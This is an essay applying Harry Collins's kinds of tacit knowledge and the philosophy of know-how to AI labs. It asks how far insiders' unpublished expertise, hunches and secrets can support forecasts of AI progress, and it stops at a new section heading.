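# Tacit knowledge in frontier AI labs and what it can tell us about the future of AI

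## Tacit knowledge and its three kinds

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses but has not put into words or any other explicit form. A cook who can smell that the onions are nearly done has some of it, and so does an office where everyone knows which deadlines are firm. The physical chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi brought the idea into the study of science in the mid-twentieth century. The sociologist Harry Collins has worked on it since the early 1970s, mostly by watching how skills pass, or fail to pass, from one laboratory to another.

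Tacit knowledge is relevant to artificial intelligence because a handful of companies, called frontier labs, train AI models that are among the most capable, and much of what their staff know about training them is unpublished. The same people make some of the most widely quoted predictions about what AI will do next. Whether their know-how supports those predictions depends a good deal on what kind of know-how it is. Some of it might be turned into statements that an outsider could check, but some may only ever help them do their jobs.

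### What a frontier lab does

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, a lab feeds the model enormous quantities of text and adjusts those numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts its data, and pretraining aims to reduce it. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematical problem, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely next time. Evaluation tests what the model can do and how it behaves. A training run is one complete process of fitting a model to data, and it can take months and cost many millions of dollars. Plenty of the know-how behind this is explicit. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), a US government research centre, set out the standard ways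 of splitting up a model that is too big for one chip, such as by layer, within a layer, or along the length of the text. Glenn Lockwood, in public notes on training at scale, explains that labs end training while the loss is still improving. They decide how much text a run should use with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate loss to computing power, data and model size.

### Copying a laser

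At the start of his 1960s book *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi claims that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people could pick a familiar face out of a million others, but they usually cannot say how they do it. Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that this claim is ambiguous. That we "cannot" tell what we know might mean that we cannot at this moment, or that we never can. It might be impossible to put each piece of the knowledge into words, or only to put all the pieces into words at once.

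Collins (1974) studied people who lacked knowledge they needed. *The TEA Set* follows physicists who were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968, kept it secret for two years and announced it in early 1970. By the summer of 1971 Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had come. A laser suits such a study because it is easy to tell whether it works. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

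Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded after the Canadians had all been in touch with one that had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or a transfer of staff. Even then the first attempt often failed, and more visits followed. One source laboratory passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found the machining impossible, but a British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Another team built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to run and gave up without finding out why. Some who succeeded had copied a short electrical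 lead without knowing that its length mattered.

Collins did not claim that building the device from print was impossible, because somebody might reinvent it without reading anything. Some of the gaps in print were also deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The study establishes that written sources did not transfer the knowledge between these laboratories, but it is much less clear why. People may have held things back, not known what the other side needed to hear, or had skills that they could not have written down if they had tried.

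For a long time, Collins's own definition did not separate these reasons. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, counted as tacit whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but either cannot or have not set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. Collins studied a measurement of how slowly the vibrations of a sapphire crystal die away. A Moscow group had made it about twenty years earlier, but nobody in the West could match the result until 1999, when a Moscow physicist worked alongside a group in Glasgow. Collins listed five sorts of knowledge that such visits can transfer, from tricks that people conceal to abilities that people have without knowing how they do it, such as speaking grammatically.

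### Four ways of making something explicit

Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) is an attempt to sort this out, and it starts from the explicit end. Knowledge is explicit, on this account, if it can pass to someone else, at least to some extent and in the right circumstances, by means of what Collins calls strings. A string is any bit of matter with a pattern on it, such as ink on paper, sound in the air or a file on a disk. The philosopher Charles Lowney, who reviewed the book in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011), sets out four things that Collins counts as making knowledge explicit:

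- Elaboration, or saying more. A long set of instructions may succeed where a short one failed.
- Transformation, or turning one string into another that people can read, as when someone decodes a secret message into English.
- Mechanization, or building a machine that does the job.
- Explanation, or giving a scientific account of the causes at work.

A piece of knowledge can be explicit in one of these senses and not in another. The standard example is riding a bicycle. Polanyi worked out that a rider who is tipping over at an angle α must steer toward the side of the tilt, into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. The curve should therefore be gentler at higher speeds and tighter when the tilt is worse. Nobody can ride a bicycle by doing this calculation, so the formula is useless to a learner as elaboration. It works well enough as explanation, and a robot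 with fast reactions might use it to stay upright. Collins concludes that balancing is not quite so tacit as it seemed, though Thornton objects that the formula describes the task and leaves out the rider's knowledge of it.

### Three obstacles

Collins divides tacit knowledge according to what stops people from stating it.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* (2011), Collins describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, or writing everything down may take more effort than anyone wants to spend. The expert may also fail to mention something because they don't realise the learner needs to hear it, which Collins calls mismatched saliences. Much of what the laser builders had to learn was relational tacit knowledge.

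Some critics would not call relational knowledge tacit at all. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013), a review from the field of science education, argues that if one person knows something and does not tell another, the knowledge is explicit for the first and the second is merely ignorant. *At the margins of tacit knowledge* (Lynch, 2013) also finds the border between tacit and explicit ambiguous in such cases. Collins keeps the label for a practical reason. Outsiders cannot distinguish relational knowledge from the deeper kinds, because they acquire all of them in the same way, by spending time with somebody who has the knowledge.

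Somatic tacit knowledge is in a person's body and brain. Its holder cannot state it, though science might in principle explain it. In one of Collins's examples, skilled typists find the keys without looking, and they slow down if they consciously go back to the rules they first learned. The obstacle is that humans have limited speed and little access to the workings of their own nervous systems, and a machine need not share those limits. *Appel à contributions/ Call for Papers*, for a Philosophia Scientiæ special issue on Collins's scheme, notes that robots that ride bicycles already exist.

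Collective tacit knowledge lies in the practices of a group. People acquire it by living in the group, and nobody yet knows how to make it explicit. Balancing a bicycle is somatic, but riding one through traffic also requires knowing local manners, such as how to catch a driver's eye at a junction without inviting the wrong response. These manners differ between Amsterdam and Delhi. Commoncog's *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, a summary for practitioners, quotes Collins's complaint about an episode of *Star Trek* in which an android sees a dance once, repeats the steps perfectly, and then improvises just as well. Collins accepts the repetition but not the improvisation, because whether a new step is stylish or foolish depends on fashion, the partner and the place. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that a social account of how people understand one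 another can explain the same things without the "collective" part.

Collins ranks relational knowledge as weak, somatic as medium and collective as strong, based on how strongly each kind resists being made explicit. According to Commoncog, the order is reversed for how hard each kind is to learn, because children absorb social conventions without noticing, while relational knowledge, which depends on how people relate to one another, can be the hardest to learn.

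### Where Collins draws the line

Collins draws a sharp line between strong tacit knowledge and the other two kinds, relational (weak) and somatic (medium). Relational and somatic knowledge are both explicable, meaning that someone, if not the holder, could in principle make them explicit. Relational knowledge needs somebody to take the trouble, and somatic knowledge needs a machine or a scientific explanation. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is somatic and therefore explicable, though some readers may think nobody could ever spell it out.

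Of the three kinds, Collins holds that only collective knowledge can't be made explicit, and he qualifies even that claim, though readers tend to overlook the qualification. The physician Stephen Henry, writing in the same issue as Lowney, took Collins to have shown that collective knowledge can never become wholly explicit, even with massive supercomputers. Collins says only that nobody can explicate it "as far as we can foresee", meaning that no series of small steps from present knowledge would make it explicit. He adds that "there is no prophecy in the book" and that some genius might produce a scientific explanation of social life tomorrow.

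Taber doubts even the hedged version, arguing that if people can detect the cues that make an action appropriate, somebody could in principle codify those cues and program them into a machine. Collins had outlined an answer in 1974, using the letter x in algebra as his example. He argued that anyone who tries to write down all the unspoken rules for using x ends up with something like a list of every use people have ever made of it, and that such a list cannot guide the next use. Whether he is right depends on how well a large enough stock of past cases can settle new ones. That is at least partly an empirical question, and Collins's wording allows that he could be wrong.

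Readers also miss that the kinds nearly always occur together in a single activity. Lowney gave a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge, and Collins replied that no craft is an example of any one kind. His own example was a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, which is collective knowledge. People in AI often mention research taste, the skill of judging which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. It can't usefully be assigned to a single kind either, so one has to break it into parts and classify those.

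Soler and Zwart (2013), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, advise anyone who calls a piece of knowledge tacit, explicable or explicit to say for whom and when, and anyone who calls it explicable or explicit to say also in which of the four senses. The date matters because knowledge changes. Collins had described several ways a difficult procedure becomes routine: people talk and the hidden detail becomes obvious, the science improves, the skill spreads by contact while still unspoken, or somebody builds the procedure into a machine. Soler and Zwart go further, suggesting that knowledge can pass from one of the three kinds to another. They also raise the possibility of tacit knowledge that is individual and intellectual, which they see no obvious place for in Collins's taxonomy. A researcher's hunch about a proof or an experiment might be an example. Calling it somatic because it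 is in the brain is defensible but stretches the word.

### A training run in trouble

Suppose a training run is in its fifth week. The loss has been falling slowly, but one night it shoots up. An engineer looks at the charts, waits a few minutes, and restarts from an earlier saved version of the model. By morning the loss is falling again. If asked how they knew what to do, the engineer would probably say "experience". Public guides to such episodes are about engineering and don't use Collins's terms, so sorting the engineer's knowledge into his three kinds means applying his scheme to a new case, and nobody has tested the result.

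Some of what the engineer knew could be written down, and some of it has been. *Loss-Spike Recovery Drill*, an unsigned tutorial, defines a loss spike as a sudden jump in the loss, usually caused by an unusual batch of data or an instability in the procedure for updating the model. Its remedy is to watch the gradient norm (roughly, the size of the change that the current data indicate), return to the last saved copy of the model (a checkpoint), skip the offending batch and resume training. The engineer will also know things that apply only to this run, for example that the last two checkpoints are suspect or that a colleague changed a setting on Tuesday. All of this is relational knowledge. It stays tacit for the person on the next shift until the engineer mentions it, and it may stay tacit for other companies for as long as the lab chooses not to share it.

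Even for this easy part, it matters which sense of "explicit" is meant. The guide *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* recounts that the team behind PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022, saw dozens of spikes at "highly irregular intervals" and never found the root cause. The team coped by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping batches that might have caused the spikes. That remedy is explicit by elaboration for anyone who has read about it, and a script could mechanize it, but it was not explicit by explanation for anyone, including the PaLM team.

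Much of the skill may lie in the few minutes of waiting, because going back to an earlier point in the run throws away work and many spikes resolve on their own. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* reproduces charts from real runs. In a 13-billion-parameter trial run for the BLOOM model, the loss spiked many times, sometimes enormously, but always recovered quickly. In an attempt at a model eight times that size, the loss spiked, began to recover and then got steadily worse. Other runs went wrong without a spike. The guide sorts these cases by what the loss did afterwards, which an engineer deciding whether to wait doesn't yet know.

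If an experienced engineer can nevertheless tell which sort of spike it is by looking at its first minutes, without being able to explain how, that is trained perception, which counts as somatic even though it involves no muscles. The drill recommends practising on small models because rehearsal "builds the reflex before the stakes are real", which seems to refer to a similar skill. Neither guide includes a measurement of how accurate engineers are. If they are accurate, a program trained on an archive of old loss curves might match them. The skill would then be explicit by mechanization, even though the engineer still couldn't put it into words.

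Some problems in a training run go unmentioned because nobody knows about them, which is different from tacit knowledge. *The post-training instrument cluster*, by von Csefalvay, describes some fine-tuning runs (further training of an existing model) in which the loss kept falling and the gradient norm looked perfect until the quality of the model's output collapsed. The only hint was a subtle shift in attention entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its attention over the text. Nobody was monitoring it, so the people running the job did not know anything was wrong.

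The rescue also requires a decision about risk. Going back loses hours of work on thousands of chips, while carrying on risks a slightly damaged model or a worse failure a week later. The engineer has to judge how big a dent in the curve is tolerable, when to wake the head of the project, and whether skipping awkward data is sensible or a way of hiding a problem. These judgements follow the team's shared standard, much like the baker's sense of an acceptable loaf, and newcomers learn it by working there. An engineer from another lab might read the curve equally well but still, by the team's standard, roll back far too readily for the first few months.

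The team could write a rule, such as rolling back whenever the loss stays a set amount above its trend for a set number of steps. This would make part of the standard explicit and help the newcomer. But the rule would need exceptions, perhaps near the end of a run or when the chips are due to go to another project, and colleagues who had never discussed such a case might still agree on what to do. Thornton quotes Collins's general principle that "Rules can never contain all the rules for their own application." Taber's doubt has some basis here, since a lab could record its decisions and try to fit a model to them. If the model's decisions kept matching the team's in situations unlike any on record, even after the team's attitude to risk had shifted, there would be little reason left to think the standard can't be made explicit. If the model could only reproduce old decisions, Collins's classification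 would stand.

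## When know-how can support a forecast

An engineer who rescues a training run knows how to do something, while someone who predicts that AI models will do most office work by 2030 claims to know that something will happen. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s over whether these are two kinds of knowledge or one. The answer doesn't determine how useful a lab's know-how is to a forecaster, but the argument clarifies what know-how is knowledge of.

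### Ryle's regress

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how to do something is really a matter of knowing truths about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs his most famous argument from three assumptions:

- Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition, meaning a statement that is either true or false.
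- Whoever does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
- To use knowledge of a proposition, a person has to contemplate that proposition.

On these assumptions, a chess player who moves a knight must first contemplate a proposition about moving knights. But contemplating is also something the player does, so the player must know how to contemplate. That consists in knowing a second proposition, which the player must contemplate too, and so on without end, so the player could never move the knight. Since people do move knights, at least one of the assumptions is false. Ryle rejected the assumption that know-how consists in knowing propositions.

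Ryle also argued that nobody could turn a stupid player into a clever one just by telling them truths. A teacher can impart a truth all at once, but people learn a procedure gradually, through training. He borrowed another argument from a Lewis Carroll puzzle, which Collins alludes to in his laser study. A student understands an argument's premises and conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this and still can't see it. More truths won't help, because the student lacks the ability to draw the inference.

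Ryle's regress argument is weaker than it looks. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that people leaving a room act on their knowledge that the door opens by turning the knob and pushing, without thinking about it. If he is right, people can use factual knowledge without contemplating it, and the regress doesn't start. One could rebuild the argument on the weaker assumption that using factual knowledge always takes some further know-how. But then using know-how presumably takes further know-how too, so Ryle's own view also leads to a regress.

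Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, thinks the recent debate has misread Ryle. On her account, he used "knowing that" in a special sense, for consulting instructions such as recipes to guide one's actions. Consulting instructions can't be what makes an action intelligent, because people can do it well or badly. Tanney argues that treating the consulting as unconscious or automatic doesn't help, because that doesn't explain why it goes right. She adds that "knowing how" and "knowing that" are often interchangeable in ordinary speech. For example, her puppy knows how to sit on command and knows that it should.

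Her version fits the training run quite well. Even with the best possible manual, an engineer still has to see which page applies to the situation. But this doesn't rule out that the engineer knows a fact nobody has put into words.

### Knowing that this is a way to do it

Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. On their analysis, a person knows how to do something if there is a relevant way of doing it that they know to be a way for them to do it. One way is enough, so somebody with a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta. Part of their case is grammatical. "Mary knows how to play the piano" looks like "Mary knows where her piano is" or "Mary knows what to do in an emergency", and in those sentences Mary knows the answer to a question. Other languages give this argument less support.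 French and Italian speakers, for example, say that somebody "knows to swim". Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, says more bluntly that people can swim, cycle and cook solely because they know facts about those activities.

The obvious reply is that facts don't seem to be enough. *Practical Modes of Presentation* (Rusu, 2025) notes that knowing that one should kick the ball in such-and-such a way is not always knowing how to score. Or suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows that this is a way they could swim, but still doesn't know how to swim.

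Stanley and Williamson answer that the beginner knows the right fact in the wrong manner. To know how to swim, a person has to grasp the way of swimming practically, or under what they call a "practical mode of presentation". Critics have complained that this is obscure, or that it reintroduces know-how under another name. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify it by comparing a practical grasp to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps the machine can already carry out. A swimmer who grasps a stroke practically would grasp it as a series of things they can already do.

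Stanley later tried to find an answer that didn't need the practical grasp. He suggested that the beginner may know only how they could swim after some lessons, whereas knowing how to swim requires knowing how they could swim in their present physical state. The philosopher Ephraim Glick gives a counterexample in which a skilled swimmer forgets how to swim, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, but she would still drown if someone threw her in the pool. This makes it hard to explain know-how without the practical grasp, though it's unclear exactly what that grasp is.

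On this view, a person can know a fact without being able to put it into words. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who acts out his technique and can say only, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The boxer knows a fact, but nobody could learn to box from his sentence. So even if Stanley and Williamson are right, a lab's tacit knowledge is no easier to write down.

### Knowing as doing

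Collins takes the opposite view. In an endnote to his 2011 reply to reviewers, he suggests starting from the idea that "to know something is to know how to do something". He thinks philosophers find tacit knowledge puzzling because they begin with a definition that suits explicit knowledge. Anyone who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride one, even if they don't know how they do it.

Collins gives this only a couple of sentences, but the philosopher Stephen Hetherington has developed a similar position at length. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hetherington holds that knowing a fact is an ability. On this view, a woman's knowledge that she is in France consists in being able to do things like say so, give her reasons and answer related questions.

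If that is right, knowing what AI will be able to do in 2030 is the ability to answer questions about it correctly. Training a model is a different ability. A baker with forty years' experience may make excellent bread but be unable to predict what a loaf will cost next spring. People who have one ability may or may not have the other, and we can't find out which by analysing the word "know".

### From "this works" to "this will happen"

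Suppose instead that Stanley and Williamson are right, and the engineer's know-how is knowledge of a fact, of the form "this is a way for me to do it." Such a fact is close to a conditional prediction, which states what will happen if somebody takes a given action in a given setting. Here the action is the engineer's own, and the setting is one the engineer knows well.

Such predictions can be very good. When the Moscow physicist came to Glasgow to help with the sapphire measurement, he would tell his hosts that a certain change to the apparatus would make the result worse. The leader of the Glasgow team told Collins that they would make the change and, "right enough", it got worse. The physicist had used this kind of apparatus for years and was predicting the effects of small adjustments to it. But on an earlier visit he had left behind a piece of sapphire that he wrongly believed to be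 of high quality. The Glasgow team spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it and never came near the Russian figure. When they wrote to him, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and found that the piece was not as good as he had said.

A trajectory forecast is a statement about what AI will be able to do, or do to the world, by some date. To get there from "this method works when we use it here", a forecaster needs several further premises:

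- **Future inputs.** The forecaster has to assume something about how much computing power, electricity, data, money and skilled labour labs will have, and when they will have it.
- **Rates of progress.** More inputs improve models at some rate, and today's methods may stop working at sizes that nobody has tried. Scaling laws help with this for loss, though loss is not what most people want to forecast.
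- **Other people's choices.** Managers have to fund the project. Rivals may get there first, a government may step in, and customers may not want the result.
- **What the words of the forecast mean.** Staff can measure a model's score on a test. Whether that score goes with "doing most office work" is a separate claim.

An engineer's skill may have little effect on a forecast that also depends on chips and management decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an engineer is 90% sure a training method will produce a certain capability this year if the lab gets its new chips by June and uses them for this project. There is a 60% chance that the chips arrive on time and, if they do, a 50% chance that managers give them to this project. The probability of getting the capability by this route is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%. If the engineer became so skilled that the 90% rose to 99%, the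 result would rise only to about 30%. Other routes to the capability, including a rival's, would add to either figure.

People inside a lab may well know more than outsiders about its chips and managers. But this is ordinary information that somebody could pass on in a sentence, and an accountant at the lab might have more of it than an engineer does.

### The short top lead

The engineer in that example at least knows which method works. The laser builders in Collins's first study did not always know even that. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that the length of one lead decided whether many of the lasers ran. The lead joined a large, heavy capacitor to the top electrode. Builders who had visited a working laboratory made a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, as they had seen there. Builders working from a circuit diagram put the capacitor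 on the bench, the natural place for something so heavy, and so needed a longer lead. A longer lead has more inductance, meaning that it resists sudden changes in current, and the laser didn't work with one because it runs on very short pulses.

Early builders who copied the short lead succeeded, even though none of them knew any fact about its length, in words or otherwise. In his sapphire paper, Collins calls this unrecognised knowledge. One scientist does something a certain way without realising it is important, a visitor picks up the habit, and neither notices that anything important has passed between them. He compares it to the varnish that Stradivarius handed on to his apprentices.

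*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that the laser builders' use of short leads wasn't knowledge at all. Thornton argues that nobody was sensitive to the length of the lead, and that the short ones were simply a by-product of copying. An example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley supports him. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that her smoking does it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but he can't stand the way she taps on the cigarette packet. Susie succeeds whenever she tries, but few people would say that she knows how to annoy Joe. The laser builders did have one advantage over Susie, because they could point to a working laser and correctly say that building one like that was a way to build a laser. Stanley and Williamson could count that as the fact the builders knew. But the builders didn't know that the length of the lead mattered, just as Susie didn't know that her tapping annoyed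 Joe.

An instruction like "build one like that" lets a forecaster predict that a close copy will probably work, but not what will happen if somebody moves the capacitor or builds a laser twice the size. Even the people who developed the more advanced version of the device couldn't always say what such changes would do. One of them told Collins that he had four theories of how it worked and that they contradicted each other.

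Experts can also be confidently wrong about why they succeed. When skilled ball players make a catch, their eyes jump ahead of the ball, but they believe they are watching it the whole time. Similarly, a team in a lab might credit a strong model to a new algorithm when most of the gain came from cleaner data carried over from an earlier project. The team could keep producing strong models as long as it used that data, but its forecasts of what the algorithm would do next would be wrong.

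### Stating and predicting

Whether anyone can put a piece of know-how into words is a separate question from whether it helps predict the future of AI. People often confuse the two. A sceptic may dismiss a researcher's hunch just because the researcher can't explain it, while an admirer may assume that people at labs have a good idea of what is coming just because they know a great deal they can't put into words.

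The two questions give four combinations. The examples below are invented, and each concerns a forecast of what AI models will be able to do in a year or two.

| | Helps to predict what AI will be able to do | Doesn't help to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody at the lab can state it** | An unpublished result: a new training method keeps improving models as the lab adds computing power | The steps for restarting a run after a loss spike |
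| **Nobody at the lab can yet state it** | A researcher's hunch about which small experiments will work at full size, if past hunches have been right often enough | An engineer's feel for whether a loss spike will pass |

Which row an item belongs in depends on the forecast. The engineer's feel for loss spikes would be excellent evidence about whether tonight's run will finish by Friday. An item's row can also change over time, because tacit knowledge can later be put into words. If somebody works out which features of a small experiment the researcher has been responding to, the hunch moves up a row, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

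### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes "helps to predict" more exact. Begin with an outsider who thinks there is a 30% chance that some capability will arrive within a year. The odds are 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. Evidence changes the odds according to how much likelier it is if the capability is coming than if it isn't, a number called the likelihood ratio:

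new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Now suppose an insider knows of an experimental result that would turn up 80% of the time if the capability were coming within a year, and 20% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, which is a probability of 12/19, or about 63%. If the insider tells the outsider about the result and the outsider believes it, the outsider's probability should rise from 30% to 63%.

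Suppose the insider also knows that the lab's engineers are very good at rescuing failed runs. If they would be equally good at it whether or not the capability was a year away, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 3 to 7 and the probability at 30%. The skill might be very valuable to the lab, and an outsider might need years to acquire it, but neither affects the calculation. In practice the ratio may not be exactly 1, since good engineers presumably speed up progress a little. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the probability from 30% to about 34%.

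Inside knowledge can also lower a forecast. If the insider knows of a failed experiment, and such a failure is four times as likely when the capability isn't coming as when it is, the outsider's 30% forecast should fall to about 10%.

An outsider learns less when an insider can't reveal the result and only seems excited, since people at labs may seem excited fairly often. If insiders would sound that way 90% of the time when the capability is coming and 60% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and the outsider should move from 30% to about 39%. A second excited insider adds little if both have seen the same experiment. An outsider who counted the experimental result itself twice, multiplying the odds by 4 each time, would reach 87% based on one experiment.

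### When a hunch is evidence

The formula can use evidence that comes without an explanation. Suppose a lab has kept a record of one researcher's hunches about whether projects would reach their goal within a year. She said yes to 60% of the projects that succeeded and 20% of those that didn't, so her yes has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a similar project starts with a 30% probability of success, her yes raises it to about 56%, even if she can only say that the project feels right.

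Both percentages matter. A colleague who says yes to everything will have said yes to every project that succeeded and every one that failed, so the ratio is 1 and their opinion provides no evidence. Knowing that 80% of someone's favourites worked out isn't enough either, since perhaps 80% of all the lab's projects do.

Often nobody has kept a record. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes what to look for in that case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were good. To their surprise, they mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation brings back a pattern stored in memory, much as a child recognises a dog without being able to say how. This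 requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and enough practice, with good feedback, for the person to learn them. An environment can be regular in this sense even if chance plays a part. Good poker players, for example, can learn to recognise favourable bets even though they lose some of them.

A person's judgement can be good evidence of what will happen even before they can explain it. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't describe how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and pieced together the cues. Some were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After confirming the findings with nurses from another hospital, the researchers turned them into a training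 programme.

Confidence is a poor guide to which intuitions are as reliable as the nurses'. When Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could predict how each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he still felt certain. Long experience and education don't guarantee accurate forecasts either. Philip Tetlock's study of political experts found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task, arguing that large-scale history is too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

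They also think it is normal for one person to have real skill at some parts of a job and none at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be bad at spotting fraud. Similarly, a lab researcher could be a fine judge of next week's experiment and no better than a newspaper reader at forecasting 2035. Researchers run many similar small experiments and soon see the results. A forecast about the next decade may take a decade to check, and by then the methods, companies and laws will probably have changed. One can measure how good AI researchers' hunches about experiments are.

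If a researcher's hunches have a good record, a lab can try to capture them in a formula. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple statistical formula to each clinician's judgements, then tried both the clinicians and the formulas on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because they were more consistent. A lab that did the same with its best researcher would make part of that researcher's judgement explicit, even if the researcher couldn't explain it.

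Feedback on a research director's judgment could be misleading because the director's decisions affect which projects succeed. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them. Similarly, a director who has a good feeling about a project can give it the best staff and the most computing power, and it may succeed for that reason, while nobody learns whether the projects denied those resources would have worked. The director's enthusiasm would still be evidence about what the lab will do next, because the director controls the budget, but it would be much weaker evidence that the director can recognize good ideas. To tell the difference, the lab could fund a few of the projects the director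 had turned down and see how many worked.

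## Relational tacit knowledge: what labs could say but have not said

Relational tacit knowledge is easier to use in a forecast than a researcher's hunch, because somebody at the lab could state it and an outsider could then work out what it implies. A hunch needs a track record before it can support a forecast, since nobody can inspect the reasons behind it. How likely somebody is to state relational knowledge depends on why nobody has stated it yet.

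Besides secrecy, effort and mismatched saliences, Collins lists two more reasons why knowledge that could be stated goes unstated. The thing may be easier to point at than to describe, or the knowledge may be unrecognised, as the importance of the laser's short lead was. Collins's sapphire paper had already listed four of these five reasons, and it treated a journal's lack of space as a form of concealment.

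Most of the examples below come from two long accounts of model-building. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes, in more than 100 pages, a large model that Microsoft AI, Microsoft's in-house AI division, built from scratch. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) explains how a team at Hugging Face, a company that releases open models and datasets, trained SmolLM3, a model with only 3 billion adjustable numbers. Neither uses Collins's terms, so deciding which variety of tacit knowledge an example belongs to takes some judgement.

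### Secrets

One of the laser scientists told Collins that he had always told other laboratories the truth, "but not the whole truth". Some of his colleagues answered any question a visitor asked but volunteered nothing, and the visitor often didn't know what to ask.

AI labs used to disclose more about their models than they do now. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the main sources of its training text and the computing power used to train it. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld all of these, along with the hardware and the training method, citing competition and safety. Google's researchers described PaLM's loss spikes in 2022, but a year later the company wouldn't disclose the size of PaLM 2. After GPT-3, Hugging Face worried that the knowledge would end up inside a few companies, and it organised the year-long project that produced the open model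 BLOOM.

Companies that publish still hold things back. Microsoft AI gives the number of layers in its model, the amount of text it used (30 trillion tokens, or words and pieces of words) and its rules for removing duplicate documents. It withholds the full list of datasets and suppliers for "privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons". It also judges its models on nearly 40 internal tests, many built from private or specially commissioned material.

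Lawsuits also show what companies regard as secret. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get trade secrets, including source code and methods for getting data centres running quickly. OpenAI denied the accusation. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint because it didn't plausibly show wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, as opposed to the people it had hired, but allowed xAI to file a new version. Court cases give a lopsided picture of what labs know, because a company has to describe a secret before a court will protect it, which leaves out knowledge such as an engineer's feel for a loss curve.

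Only some of the secrets that labs keep would change a forecast of AI progress. The names of Microsoft's data suppliers, for instance, would mostly just help a rival. Its scores on private tests would be more informative, because public tests can end up in training data. Microsoft AI explains that people copy the questions and answers of public tests onto websites, which labs then collect to train models. Its team noticed that adding data meant to improve coding sometimes raised scores on obscure general knowledge, possibly because the data contained the test. A lab with several years of scores on questions that no model could have seen would have better evidence about the rate of progress than anyone who relies on public tests. A lab's unpublished scaling-law fits would give it a similar advantage.

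xAI's alleged secrets also divide this way. Source code would help a competitor train a model. Knowing how quickly a company can build a data centre would help anyone who has to assume something about future computing power, even someone with no interest in building one.

The most useful secret for a forecaster may be the bare fact that a method works. A physicist told Collins how hard it was to start a helium–neon laser, and said that anyone who didn't already know it could work would never believe it, but "once you know it will go you can do it." Knowing that a method works may be all a forecaster needs, even though it doesn't tell an outsider how to use the method. A lab that announces a striking result reveals that its method works, even if it withholds everything else.

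### Things that have to be shown

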